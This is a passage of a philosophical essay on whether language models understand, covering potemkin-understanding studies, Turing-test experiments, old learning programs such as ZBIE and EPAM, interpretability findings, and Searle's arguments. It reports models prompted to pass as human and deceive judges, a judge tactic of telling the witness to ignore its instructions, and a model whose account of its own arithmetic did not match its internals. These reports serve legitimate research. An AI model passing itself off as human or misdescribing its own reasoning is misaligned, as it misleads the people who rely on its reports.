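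The weakest part of the study is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of errors that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not report how people scored on the same tasks. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. The researchers accept that giving a definition may be too weak a test, and repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone that also required correct answers to several classification questions. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. This makes it less likely that the models had merely recited definitions, but it does not show how often people fail in the same way.

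They also devised an automatic method, in which a model that has answered an exam question correctly writes related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. The method gave an average potemkin rate of 0.62, again on a doubled scale, which they describe as a lower bound. This result is weaker evidence of a specifically non-human failure, because people who get one exam question right often get a related one wrong.

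The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its rates do not describe current systems. The results also depend on how the researchers asked the questions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one testing set-up unless it specifies how the testers drew out the ability. Models that fail when they must answer at once, without examples or tools, often succeed with better prompting.

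Newer models still show a related gap between two uses of the same knowledge. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. On the simplest set of tasks, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower, and both had a large gap on tasks involving computer code. The models had to answer without first reasoning step by step, which may have made the gap larger. People also recognise more than they can recall, so the gap alone is not a sign of a non-human kind of understanding.

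### Conversation with a judge

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent Turing tests. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they describe a version in which a judge talked for five minutes with either a person or a machine and then said which it was. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, 22% of the time. They correctly identified real people 67% of the time.

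In Turing's own three-party version of the test, the judge talks to both a person and a machine, so she can compare them directly before saying which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants took turns as the judge and the human witness. The judge exchanged messages with the human and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes.

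Some models received little more than the rules of the game and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate in the table is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, so guessing would produce 50%. There were 1,023 games in all.

| Machine | Undergraduate judges | Prolific judges | Overall |
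|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. This rule is lenient because the fewer games there are, the harder it is to show that a result differs from chance. By that rule, even GPT-4.5 without a persona passed among the Prolific workers, with 32 wins in 76 games. GPT-4.5 with the persona did much better than the rule required, since judges in both groups picked it significantly more often than the real person. Strictly speaking, the judges could tell the two apart but drew the wrong conclusion about which was human, and reversing their verdicts would have made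 them right 73% of the time.

ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were not just guessing or accepting anything that replied. But GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can summarise a novel and ELIZA only rearranges what people type. The persona also doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model, so the score cannot simply measure how much a model understands. Judges probably recognised the polite, well-informed manner of an ordinary chatbot. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test, "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness".

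The judges' questions support his view. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style, such as a typo. The judges who typed nonsense or used tricks such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions were most often right, but few did this. Half the games had eight messages or fewer, so a program that passed had typically done much less than a reading test demands.

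Judges still often mistook programs for people when they had more time. Jones and Bergen ran a replication with 205 new participants and 396 games, in which every conversation lasted fifteen minutes. Dolan reported in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026) that GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% and ELIZA 17%.

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen repeated the test in Finland (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected the machine to fail, reasoning that models are trained on relatively little Finnish and that everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They also gave the model, ChatGPT 5.2, a description of the experiment and let it write its own instructions. This addresses the complaint that researchers had done part of the machine's work by inventing a persona for it.

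Each of the 36 Finnish judges questioned a person and the model in writing, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen subtract the wrong verdicts from the right ones and divide by the total, which gives 1/36, or about 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The model therefore passed by the rule they had registered in advance. But with so few judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the judges may have been noticeably better than chance.

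Judges who relied on language, especially slang as a sign of a human writer, were wrong more often than right. Judges did somewhat better when they asked about memories and tastes or drew on what they knew about language models. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the facts and slang right but could not discuss fear convincingly.

Imitating a particular person is harder than passing as human. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave a language model ten years of one researcher's private messages and asked the researcher's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. Judges picked the real researcher over the model in 13 of 20 rounds. When the model competed against a friend imitating the researcher, judges preferred the model in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and Wellyanto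 and colleagues rightly treat both as only suggestive.

Machines have been less convincing in speech. In *Human or Machine?*, a 2026 speech-to-speech Turing test, people correctly classified 73% of spoken dialogues overall and 84% of those between a person and a machine. Better judges might also detect machines more often in writing. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of written dialogues and asked them which one was between two people. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%. Machines can therefore pass with ordinary judges even when their writing contains clues that other judges could use.

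### How much a pass is worth

In *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976), the philosopher James Moor argued that the test should not be used to define thinking, but that a pass would be good inductive evidence of thinking, which later evidence could overturn. Simon and Eisenstadt could take the same view of a pass after their concession to Searle.

How strong the evidence is depends on how often machines that do not understand would also pass. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that, before any test, the probability that a machine understands is 0.1. A machine that understands passes with probability 0.9, and one that does not passes with probability 0.3. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of understanding after a pass:

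P(understands | passes) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25

In the same calculation with 1,000 machines, 100 understand, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 that do not understand, 270 pass. So of the 360 machines that pass, only 90 understand.

Testers could add controls, such as new questions and altered versions of old ones. If these cut the probability that a machine without understanding passes from 0.3 to 0.03, only 27 of the 900 such machines pass. Then 90 of the 117 machines that pass understand, so the probability that a passing machine understands rises from 0.25 to about 0.77. If the testers instead keep the original test and every machine that understands passes it, that probability rises only to 0.27. A stricter test may also fail some machines that do understand, but if the controls lowered the pass rate of those machines from 0.9 to 0.6, the probability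 that a passing machine understands would still be about 0.69.

A perfect score on a published reading test may be weaker evidence of understanding than a mediocre score on new questions. Oskar Pfungst learned more about the horse Clever Hans by whispering numbers in his ear than he could have learned from another hundred correct sums. Jones and Bergen's Turing tests control for judges who would accept ELIZA, but not for a model that talks like a young person on the internet and understands little. Nobody knows how likely a system as fluent as GPT-4.5 would be to pass without understanding, because there is no agreed example of such a system to test.

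The starting probability also matters. Someone whom Searle has nearly convinced might start at 0.001 instead of 0.1, and even the well-controlled test would raise the probability only to about 0.03. Someone who thinks machines are equally likely to pass with or without understanding should not change their mind at all, however many tests machines pass.

The performance reading of empirical strong AI concerns only what programs can do, so this uncertainty does not affect it. Programs now meet two of the ordinary criteria in writing. They answer questions about a passage as well as ordinary people do, and they can keep up a short conversation that ordinary judges cannot reliably tell from a person's. The evidence on translation is more limited, and people can still usually recognise a machine by its speech. Models from 2024 and early 2025 applied concepts less reliably than they defined them.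 It is unclear whether this is still true of their successors, and a fair test would need new questions and a group of people who answered the same ones.

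## What the inside of a program shows about understanding

A test score shows what a program answers but not how it gets the answer. Simon and Eisenstadt thought understanding was easier to establish in a machine than in a person because we can look at the machine's program to see how it gets its answers.

The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in his *Monadology*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts working on one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Searle held a similar view of androids. He granted that if an android behaved just like a person, it would be reasonable to credit it with understanding until we learned that it was a computer handling symbols by their form. For Searle,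 then, looking inside removes the evidence of understanding that behavior had given us, whereas Simon and Eisenstadt look inside to find such evidence.

Leibniz's visitor wouldn't find a perception in an enlarged brain either, since he would see cells releasing chemicals at each other, so his failure to find one in the mill is weak evidence that none is there. Simon and Eisenstadt had something more definite to look for, namely intensions, the conditions that determine what a word applies to. According to the Encyclopedia, they wrote that programs learn "intensions by associating words and other linguistic structure with their denotations", which the programs detect through sensory stimuli.

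Their chapter discusses three programs, but neither the Encyclopedia nor Rapaport's review names them. Simon and Eisenstadt's 1998 paper cites work on two programs that learn by association. These may or may not be among the three, but they show what Simon's group could find by reading a program.

### A program that learned some Russian

Siklossy (1968), in *Natural Language Learning by Computer*, describes ZBIE, a program he wrote under Simon's guidance. He took the idea from I. A. Richards's picture books, which teach a language by printing sentences beside drawings, so that students can work out the words and grammar without using their own language. Because ZBIE could not take drawings as input, Siklossy described each situation in a notation of his own and gave the program that description and a Russian sentence.

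In this notation (BE (MAN) HERE) means that a man is here, and the brackets around MAN mean that the sentence calls him "he". SPEAKING marks the person who is talking and SPOKEN the person he is talking to. These were the first seven inputs:

| | Description | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (BE (MAN) HERE) | on zdes | he is here |
| 2 | (BE (MAN) THERE) | on tam | he is there |
| 3 | (BE (SPEAKING MAN) HERE) | ya zdes | I am here |
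| 4 | (BE (SPOKEN BOY) HERE) | ty zdes | you are here |
| 5 | (BE (MAN) HERE) | on zdes | he is here |
| 6 | (BE (SPEAKING MAN) MAN) | ya muzhchina | I am a man |
| 7 | (BE (MAN) MAN) | on muzhchina | he is a man |

The first two descriptions differ only in HERE and THERE, and their sentences only in "zdes" and "tam", so ZBIE pairs HERE with "zdes" and THERE with "tam". It pairs what remains, (BE (MAN)), with "on". From the third input, it pairs (BE (SPEAKING MAN)) with "ya". Both of these descriptions contain BE, but "on" and "ya" have nothing in common, so ZBIE treats BE as having no Russian counterpart. It then builds a pattern with three slots and a rule to skip the first, translate the second, and then translate the third.

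The fourth input has two items that the new pattern cannot yet translate. ZBIE provisionally translates HERE as "zdes", as in its older pattern, which leaves "ty" for the boy. The fifth input repeats the first and adds "on" to the new pattern, and the sixth adds "muzhchina". From the seventh description, ZBIE produces "on muzhchina", a sentence it had not been given before, and only then compares it with the correct Russian.

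Anyone who reads ZBIE's memory can also predict what it will do in untried cases. After the sixth input, the pattern can combine three people with two endings to translate six sentences, four of which ZBIE had already encountered. The other two are "on muzhchina" and "ty muzhchina", or "you are a man", which it would produce even when the person described is a boy. Carnap had this advantage in mind when he said that a linguist can learn more from a robot's structure than from questioning it case by case.

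Reading the memory can also reveal structure that nobody put there. In Russian, the word for "this" changes with the noun's gender: "etot" for "boy", "eta" for "girl" and "eto" for "tree". Siklossy's notation does not mark gender. But when ZBIE tried to reuse "etot" for the girl, the result conflicted with the sentence it had been given, so it built a separate pattern for her and later another for the tree. It then correctly added "that boy" and "that girl" to the first two patterns. Siklossy notes that this depended on the order in which ZBIE considered its options. If the order had been different, ZBIE would have grouped the boy with the tree and later made mistakes.

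ZBIE's German lessons show why judging whether a program understands requires looking at more than its answers. In German, "sie" means both "she" and "they". ZBIE was given "sie ist hier" (she is here) and "sie sind dort" (they are there). Because "sie" and BE occurred in both, it recorded "sie" as the verb, "ist" as the word for the woman and "sind" as the word for the men. It still translated "she is here" correctly with these entries, so a tester who saw only that answer would have missed the mistake in its memory. After ZBIE was given "er ist hier" (he is here) and "wir sind hier" (we are here), it built better patterns and no longer reached the faulty one for these sentences.

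### What the symbols are connected to

ZBIE connects "muzhchina" with MAN, but MAN is only a symbol that Siklossy typed. If he had typed X17 instead throughout, the program would have learned the same Russian. It has no test for telling a man from a boy or a lamp post. Siklossy himself put "understands" in quotation marks when he wrote that the program understood the notation to the extent that it recognised the basic units, and he said that it had so far made no use of the content of the situations.

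He also says he tried to learn Hebrew from the corresponding picture book and gave up, partly because he could not tell what the pictures were supposed to mean. ZBIE did not have to interpret pictures, because he had already done so by writing a description of each scene. So before the program started, he had already done much of what a child has to do to learn a first language.

EPAM, the other program, comes closer to having a condition of the right kind. Edward Feigenbaum and Simon developed it around 1960 as a model of how people memorise nonsense syllables, and the version cited in 1998, EPAM IV, simulates expert memory. It sorts stimuli through a tree of tests and adds a test when it needs to distinguish two of them. Suppose it has learned DAX and JIR, which a single test on the first letter separates. If DUP arrives, that test sends it to where DAX is stored. The program detects the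 mismatch and adds a test on the last letter. The route to DAX now amounts to the condition that the first letter is D and the last is X. Anyone reading the tree can tell that DIX will take the same route and that EPAM will misidentify it as DAX.

In Carnap's terms, this condition is an intension, though too broad a one. It applies to stimuli themselves, not just to descriptions of them. But EPAM does not use the syllables to say anything, and ZBIE, which does form sentences, cannot sort stimuli.

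Rapaport similarly complained that each of the three programs in the 2002 chapter implements only a partial theory of language understanding. One answer is that people's understanding can be partial too. A tourist who knows forty words of Russian understands some Russian. But she can also see a man, look for him and work out where he has gone, and she connects her Russian words with all of that. Georges Rey's sketch of a "modest mind", summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, suggests what else a program would need. Such a mind perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions from its goals and its picture of the world, and converts sentences into its own internal representations and back, a conversion that ZBIE partly performs.

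So the objection succeeds against the claim that somebody had already programmed a computer to understand natural language. It does not show that nobody could. Rapaport's own theory, syntactic semantics, gives some reason to think that these programs were on the right track, because it holds that a word's meaning can consist in its relation to the system's own internal representations. ZBIE has such relations, but they connect words only to symbols that its programmer supplied.

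### What it takes to recognise Gödel's theorem

Seeing men and hearing syllables is of little use for understanding a proof, which makes Simon and Eisenstadt's 1998 paper on Gödel's theorem a useful example. The theorem depends on giving every formula and every proof in a formal system a code number. Let Prf(x, y) mean that x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y. Gödel showed how to construct a formula G, with code g, that is equivalent within the system to

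¬∃x Prf(x, g)

Read as arithmetic, G means that no number has a certain complicated property. Given the code, it also means that G has no proof. Suppose the system could prove G. Some number n would then encode the proof. Since proofs can be checked mechanically, the system could also prove Prf(n, g), and from that ∃x Prf(x, g), which contradicts G. So if the system is consistent, it cannot prove G. Under a slightly stronger assumption, it cannot prove the negation of G either.

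A program can check a fully written-out version of this argument line by line just by comparing the shapes of formulas, without anything that connects "Prf" with proofs. A person who checked the lines this way would know that the derivation followed the rules, but not that it was Gödel's theorem, or even that it was about a formal system. This is why Simon and Eisenstadt say that she needs a semantics.

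Since they model her as a Turing machine with sensory inputs, her semantics consists of further structures and processes inside the machine, which an investigator could look for. A program that just checks proofs would contain only the rules of inference. One with the semantics would also contain the code and use it, for instance, to work out that a proof of G would make the system inconsistent.

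Roger Penrose draws a very different conclusion from the same theorem. He thinks mathematicians can do something that no computation can, so their thinking must involve non-computational physical processes. Rapaport answers that a person or a computer could use two formal systems together, one to prove formulas and one to represent what they are about. The second might determine that a formula is true even when the first cannot prove it, although both systems only manipulate symbols.

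This is a good answer to Penrose and it fits the 1998 model well. It is most convincing for arithmetic, where it arguably doesn't matter what numbers are as long as the structure is right. But it does matter what hamburgers are, because even if a second set of symbols reproduced all the relations between hamburgers, buns and restaurants, we could still ask what makes those symbols about hamburgers.

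### Can anyone read a learned network?

Simon's programs were readable because people had designed them. ZBIE built its own patterns, but in a format Siklossy had chosen. A language model's rules come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, and a reader could learn almost nothing from a printout of them.

The philosopher Andy Clark argued in 1991 that networks might be better candidates for understanding than rule-based programs. He agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, at least if knowing involves understanding. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the important feature of brains is their flexible, fine-grained structure, which networks can share and rule-based programs lack.

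Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what trained networks compute. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using more readable units, called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For each prompt they drew a graph showing which features had influenced which others, then checked the graph by changing features in the original model.

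One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completed with "Austin". The graph showed an intermediate step rather than only a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features and inserted features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Inserting features for other places changed the answer in corresponding ways.

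They also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the processing was the same in all three languages. Shared features represented smallness and oppositeness, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. When they replaced the feature for "small" with one for "hot", it gave words for "cold". The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Siklossy had to give ZBIE a notation that was neither Russian nor German, but this model developed something similar through training.

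The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only part of the computation and did not explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. The Dallas graph also contained a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin beside the route through Texas, so the model was both working out the answer and, to some extent, recalling it. These results are for a model from 2024, and we can't infer from them how much of a newer model anyone can understand.

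To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to determine its last digit, and combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, but that explanation did not match what the researchers found inside the model.

We should therefore be cautious about models' statements about their own understanding. The Encyclopedia reports a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words and, after further questions, that it had no genuine comprehension. Neither answer is much evidence unless we have an independent reason to think it reflects what happens in the network.

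### Structures that track the world, and shortcuts

A network can also keep track of a changing situation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the names of the squares played in games of Othello, listed in order, without giving it the board or the rules. The researchers could still read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model mostly predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that could not arise in a real game.

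To read the board from inside the network, Li and colleagues looked for black and white pieces, and they needed a fairly complicated method to find them. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler method works if we ask whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. If we fail to find some structure in a network, it may only be because we looked for it using our categories instead of the network's.

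Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use findings of this kind in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a philosophical paper from 2025. They take one sort of understanding to consist in seeing connections, and they argue that language models have internal structures that work analogously. They distinguish three levels of it:

- Conceptual understanding: the model has a feature that connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, such as "small" and "petit".
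- Understanding of the state of the world: the model connects features according to the facts and keeps up with changes, as the Othello model does with the board.
- Principled understanding: the model stops relying on a collection of memorised facts and finds a general procedure that connects them.

The usual example of the third is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It saw fewer than a third of the possible sums. At first it memorised them and failed on the rest, but after much more training it could do nearly all of them. Inside, the researchers found that it had come to represent numbers as angles and to combine them using identities such as

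cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The memorising network and the later one give the same answers to the sums in the training set, so we can tell them apart only by testing them on new sums or looking inside them. The difference between them is a small-scale version of the difference between Block's lookup table and a machine that works out its answers.

Beckmann and Queloz do not conclude that models understand as people do. They emphasise that a model often handles one task through several mechanisms at once, some general and some shallow, as in the Dallas example. People also mix knowledge with rules of thumb, so a shortcut is no reason to discount the general mechanism beside it. But the shortcut does make a particular correct answer hard to interpret, since we may not know which mechanism produced it.

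Someone who agrees with Searle can accept all these findings and still deny that a network's way of seeing connections is seeing at all. But he can no longer say that the inside of such a model resembles a list of stock replies. Although a language model is far harder to read than ZBIE, Simon and Eisenstadt's comparison with people still partly holds, because nobody can replace a person's thought of Texas with a thought of California and see whether she then says "Sacramento".

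### Are these structures intensions?

A feature might only correlate with a model's use of the word "Texas", becoming active whenever the model writes about Texas without affecting its output. The interventions rule this out for the features in the Dallas example, because changing those features changed the answer in the way we would expect from their labels.

An intension in Carnap's sense is a condition for applying a word. ZBIE has no such condition. EPAM has one, but it tests only a few letters. A language model that works only with text can at least accept or reject a word for a described case, and Carnap allowed described cases too. If researchers found the features the model relied on to do this for "horse", they would have found a large part of what Carnap was looking for.

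But researchers take a further step when they label a feature "Texas". They choose the label from the passages that activate the feature, and "talk about Texas" would fit those passages equally well. This is Quine's rabbit problem again, and more passages will not solve it, because every input to the model is text.

Models that accept images are a better test. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had used only text to find it. It connects the name with the bridge's appearance, as a condition for applying the name should. But it also responded, more weakly, to some related things, so it does not sharply distinguish the bridge from them. When the researchers forced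 the feature far above its normal strength, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

It is reasonable to call a feature like this part of an intension, because it helps determine what the model applies a word to, works for new cases, and has the right kind of effect on what the model says. A whole intension would have to settle what the word does and does not apply to, and researchers have so far traced that for very few words in any large model. Even if the intension were complete, Searle could still ask whether the word meant anything to the model.

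## Whether the empirical claim escapes Searle's objections

Searle can still ask whether a machine's words mean anything to it, however much we learn about how it works. To judge whether this doubt counts against Simon and Eisenstadt, we need to know how the thesis they kept relates to the one they gave up.

### One program, two results

Suppose there is only one program for conversing in Chinese, P, and only a computer and a man with a rule book run it.

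| | Runs P | Passes the Turing test | Understands Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | yes | yes | yes |
| Man | yes | yes | no |

Here the man is a counterexample to both versions of logical strong AI, since he runs the program and passes the test without understanding. But the computer makes the mental reading of empirical strong AI true, because it is a programmed computer that understands. So a person can reject the logical thesis and accept the empirical one without contradiction, though the example does not show that anyone could build such a computer.

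The program version could also be true while the empirical thesis is false. Suppose P gives understanding to whatever runs it, but only a brain can run it, because no computer that people could build would be powerful enough. Then no computer would understand, even though running P guarantees understanding. If engineers did run P on a computer, however, that computer would have to understand.

Simon and Eisenstadt accept the combination in the table, so they cannot use P to explain why only the computer understands. The man runs P too. P may still be necessary. If a gardener waters two pots and only one contains a seed, the water does not explain why only that pot produces a plant, though the plant needed it. Similarly, the computer might stop understanding if someone deleted P. But a defender of the empirical thesis has to name something else that the computer has and the man lacks.

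One candidate is speed, which depends on the hardware. In 1987 Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that cannot keep up with changes around it cannot fend for itself, however complex it is. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that meeting extraterrestrials who thought a thousand times faster than we do would have no bearing on whether we understand our own languages.

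Another candidate is the hardware's material. Searle wrote in 1990 that, for all anyone knew, people might be able to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. But if the silicon is part of why a computer understands, the program is not the whole reason. Searle pointed out that supporters of strong AI would not want to say this, because they think the material is irrelevant.

On Simon and Eisenstadt's account, programs learn words by associating them with things they detect through their senses, so the computer would differ from the man in the room in its senses and its history. The man has only ever associated Chinese words with other shapes. He could run the same program the computer had when it finished learning and still lack the experience that produced it.

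A defender can avoid this consequence by using the systems reply to deny that the man is a counterexample. The table would then need another row for the whole system of man and rule book, and that system might understand. But a defender who gives this reply has no reason to concede the program version to Searle.

### Who holds which view

The two theses allow four combinations. Someone has come close to holding each of them.

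| Does some program or test guarantee understanding? | Does or could a programmed computer understand? | Closest holder |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Kurzweil |
| Yes | Probably not | Dennett in 1987 |
| No | Yes | Simon and Eisenstadt |
| No | Not just by running a program | Searle |

Ray Kurzweil accepts the behavioural version of the logical thesis. In 2002 he agreed with Searle that existing computers did not understand language, because they could not hold a convincing conversation. He expected future machines, built on different principles, to do better.

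Dennett fits his row less neatly. He thought that the right program could give something a mind, but doubted that anything except an organic brain could run it. He also would not have called something intelligent if it ran the right program extremely slowly, so the guarantee he had in mind must be limited to programs that run fast enough.

In 1990 Searle wrote that he had not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think". He even argued that some computers do think, namely brains, since computers can simulate brains at some levels and anything a computer can simulate trivially counts as a computer. He said it was "up for grabs" whether people could create an artificial thinker, but he denied that anything could think just by running a program. If the empirical thesis says only that some computer could understand, for whatever reason, Searle has not ruled it out.

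Hauser separates the possible claims more finely than Searle does:

- Possible AI: computers can think, or someday will.
- Actual AI: some computers already think.
- Essential AI: thinking is the right kind of computation, so whatever computes in the right way thinks, and whatever thinks computes in the right way.

Essential AI goes further than the program version of logical strong AI, because it also implies that people think by computing. Hauser argues that Searle's argument targets Essential AI, but that Searle's labels encourage readers to think it also refutes the other two claims. Searle presents strong AI and weak AI as alternatives, and Hauser takes weak AI to include the view that computers merely simulate thinking. A reader who believes that Searle has refuted strong AI may therefore conclude that this view is true. That doesn't follow, just as a proof that flying is not the same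 thing as flapping wings would not show that birds can't fly.

Hauser believes computers already think, a view he calls "naive AI". We say that a pocket calculator works out that 7 + 5 is 12 and detects which keys we press, and he thinks we should take such descriptions literally unless given a good reason not to. The philosopher Fred Dretske agrees with Searle that people use adding machines to add, but the machines do not literally add. Since philosophers disagree even about a calculator, our ordinary ways of describing machines are weak evidence that a computer understands a story.

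Hauser's explanation of why so many researchers felt threatened by Searle is more useful here. They believed computers could think because they accepted a general theory that thinking is a kind of computation and that a digital computer can compute anything computable, given enough time and memory. Searle attacks the first part of this theory, but someone who argues from working programs instead, as Simon and Eisenstadt did, does not need the theory.

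### A dilemma for the empirical thesis

The empirical thesis escapes Searle's objections if it is a claim about performance, because he sets no limit on what programs can do. It is much more interesting as a claim about minds, but Searle objects to the reasons people give for that claim.

Better test scores will not resolve the disagreement. Searle agreed with AI researchers who complain that critics keep moving the goalposts, for instance by saying that a computer can do arithmetic but can't fall in love. He thought arithmetic and love raise the same problem. In his football metaphor, the computer "is not playing that game," so it has not stopped short of the goal line.

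The example of the computer and the man shows that Searle needs more than his refutation of logical strong AI to reject the mental reading. Some of his other objections are conceptual and depend on what notions such as simulation or meaning involve, while others are empirical claims about brains and computers. Searle needs evidence for these empirical claims, as Simon and Eisenstadt do for theirs.

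### Brains and their causal powers

Searle's central empirical claim is that brains cause minds. In 1990 he gave the example of thirst, some kinds of which occur when the molecule angiotensin II makes neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. He inferred that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. Similarly, an electric engine must produce at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast.

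Hauser objects that this inference depends on what "equivalent" means. If it means only "also able to cause minds", the inference is trivially correct, but then we cannot say that computers lack equivalent powers without already knowing that they have no minds. If it means "the same in every way", computers certainly lack equivalent powers, but they might still cause minds, just as dynamite can kill people without having all the powers of an atomic bomb.

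A more sensible meaning would be "equivalent in the respects that matter", as with the engines. But even then, Hauser argues, different machines can produce the same result by different means. A petrol engine's power depends on the volume of its cylinders and how much it compresses the fuel mixture. An electric motor has no cylinders or compression, but it still produces power. So even if researchers found that thinking in brains depended on chemistry, computers might still think by electrical switching.

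John Haugeland, whom Damper quotes, agrees with Searle that a thinking machine needs the right causal powers, and he regards serious AI as a proposal about what kind of powers these are. Steven Pinker makes such a proposal when he says that the pattern of connections that processes information seems to be what matters in the brain. He also mentions a science fiction story about aliens who cannot believe that humans think, because our heads are full of meat.

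Searle adds that no machine could acquire the necessary powers just by running a formal program. This repeats the conclusion of his argument against logical strong AI, and it leaves open what a machine with senses and a history of learning could do. But he is right that brains are the only things we know to cause minds, and that we don't know which of their features are essential. We therefore have more reason to doubt that a computer understands than that a person does.

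### Simulation and information

Searle also objects that a simulation of something is not the real thing. He wrote that nobody can drive a car by simulating burning petrol, or expects to get wet in a pool of ping-pong balls that represent water molecules. This conceptual point is correct as a warning about simulations in general, since a model always leaves something out.

But what a model leaves out may not matter. Rapaport argues that simulated information is real information. A photocopy of a book contains the same information as the book, because information depends on an abstract structure that copying preserves. He thinks simulated cognition can be real cognition too.

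A photocopy of a book contains the book's information but does not understand it, so having information is not enough for understanding. If understanding consists in having information and using it in certain ways, a computer that simulated those uses would understand. If understanding also depends on some physical process, as digestion does, the simulation might not understand. Searle finds it obvious that simulated cognition will not have the effects of real neurobiology, but this assumes that understanding is more like digestion than like information. That assumption is a theory about understanding, and it does not follow from the meaning of "simulation".

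### Meaning that comes from users

A shopping list is about milk and eggs because people use it that way. Searle calls this meaning derived and contrasts it with the intrinsic meaning of a thought, which is about milk whether or not anyone interprets it. In his view, the meaning of a computer's symbols is also derived. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that people who attribute derived meaning to something always depend on the intrinsic intentionality of their own minds.

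This distinction is conceptual, and some of Searle's opponents, including Jerry Fodor, accept it. Dennett rejects it. He thinks that attributing beliefs to a person or a machine is a way of predicting behaviour, so people have no intrinsic kind of meaning that machines could lack. This seems hard to accept about one's own thoughts, and Simon and Eisenstadt do not need to accept it. They could grant that thoughts have intrinsic meaning and argue that a machine's internal states can have it too.

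The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room". The sentence is about this particular robot because the robot's location helped to cause it. Anyone who thought it was about a different robot would be wrong, which would be impossible if the sentence had only the meaning that observers gave it. In Searle's story, by contrast, the man can read the Chinese symbols as chess moves, and nothing connects the symbols with chess or with anything else he can detect.

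However, understanding requires more than being about something. A photograph of Turing is about Turing, whatever the viewer thinks, but it does not understand anything. To understand, a machine would also have to use its internal states, for instance to find the clock-room or answer questions about it.

Dretske thinks a machine also needs the right history, because he holds that natural selection and learning give states their genuine content. Philosophers illustrate this by imagining that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. The copy would talk exactly like her, but on Dretske's view it would have no beliefs, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money.

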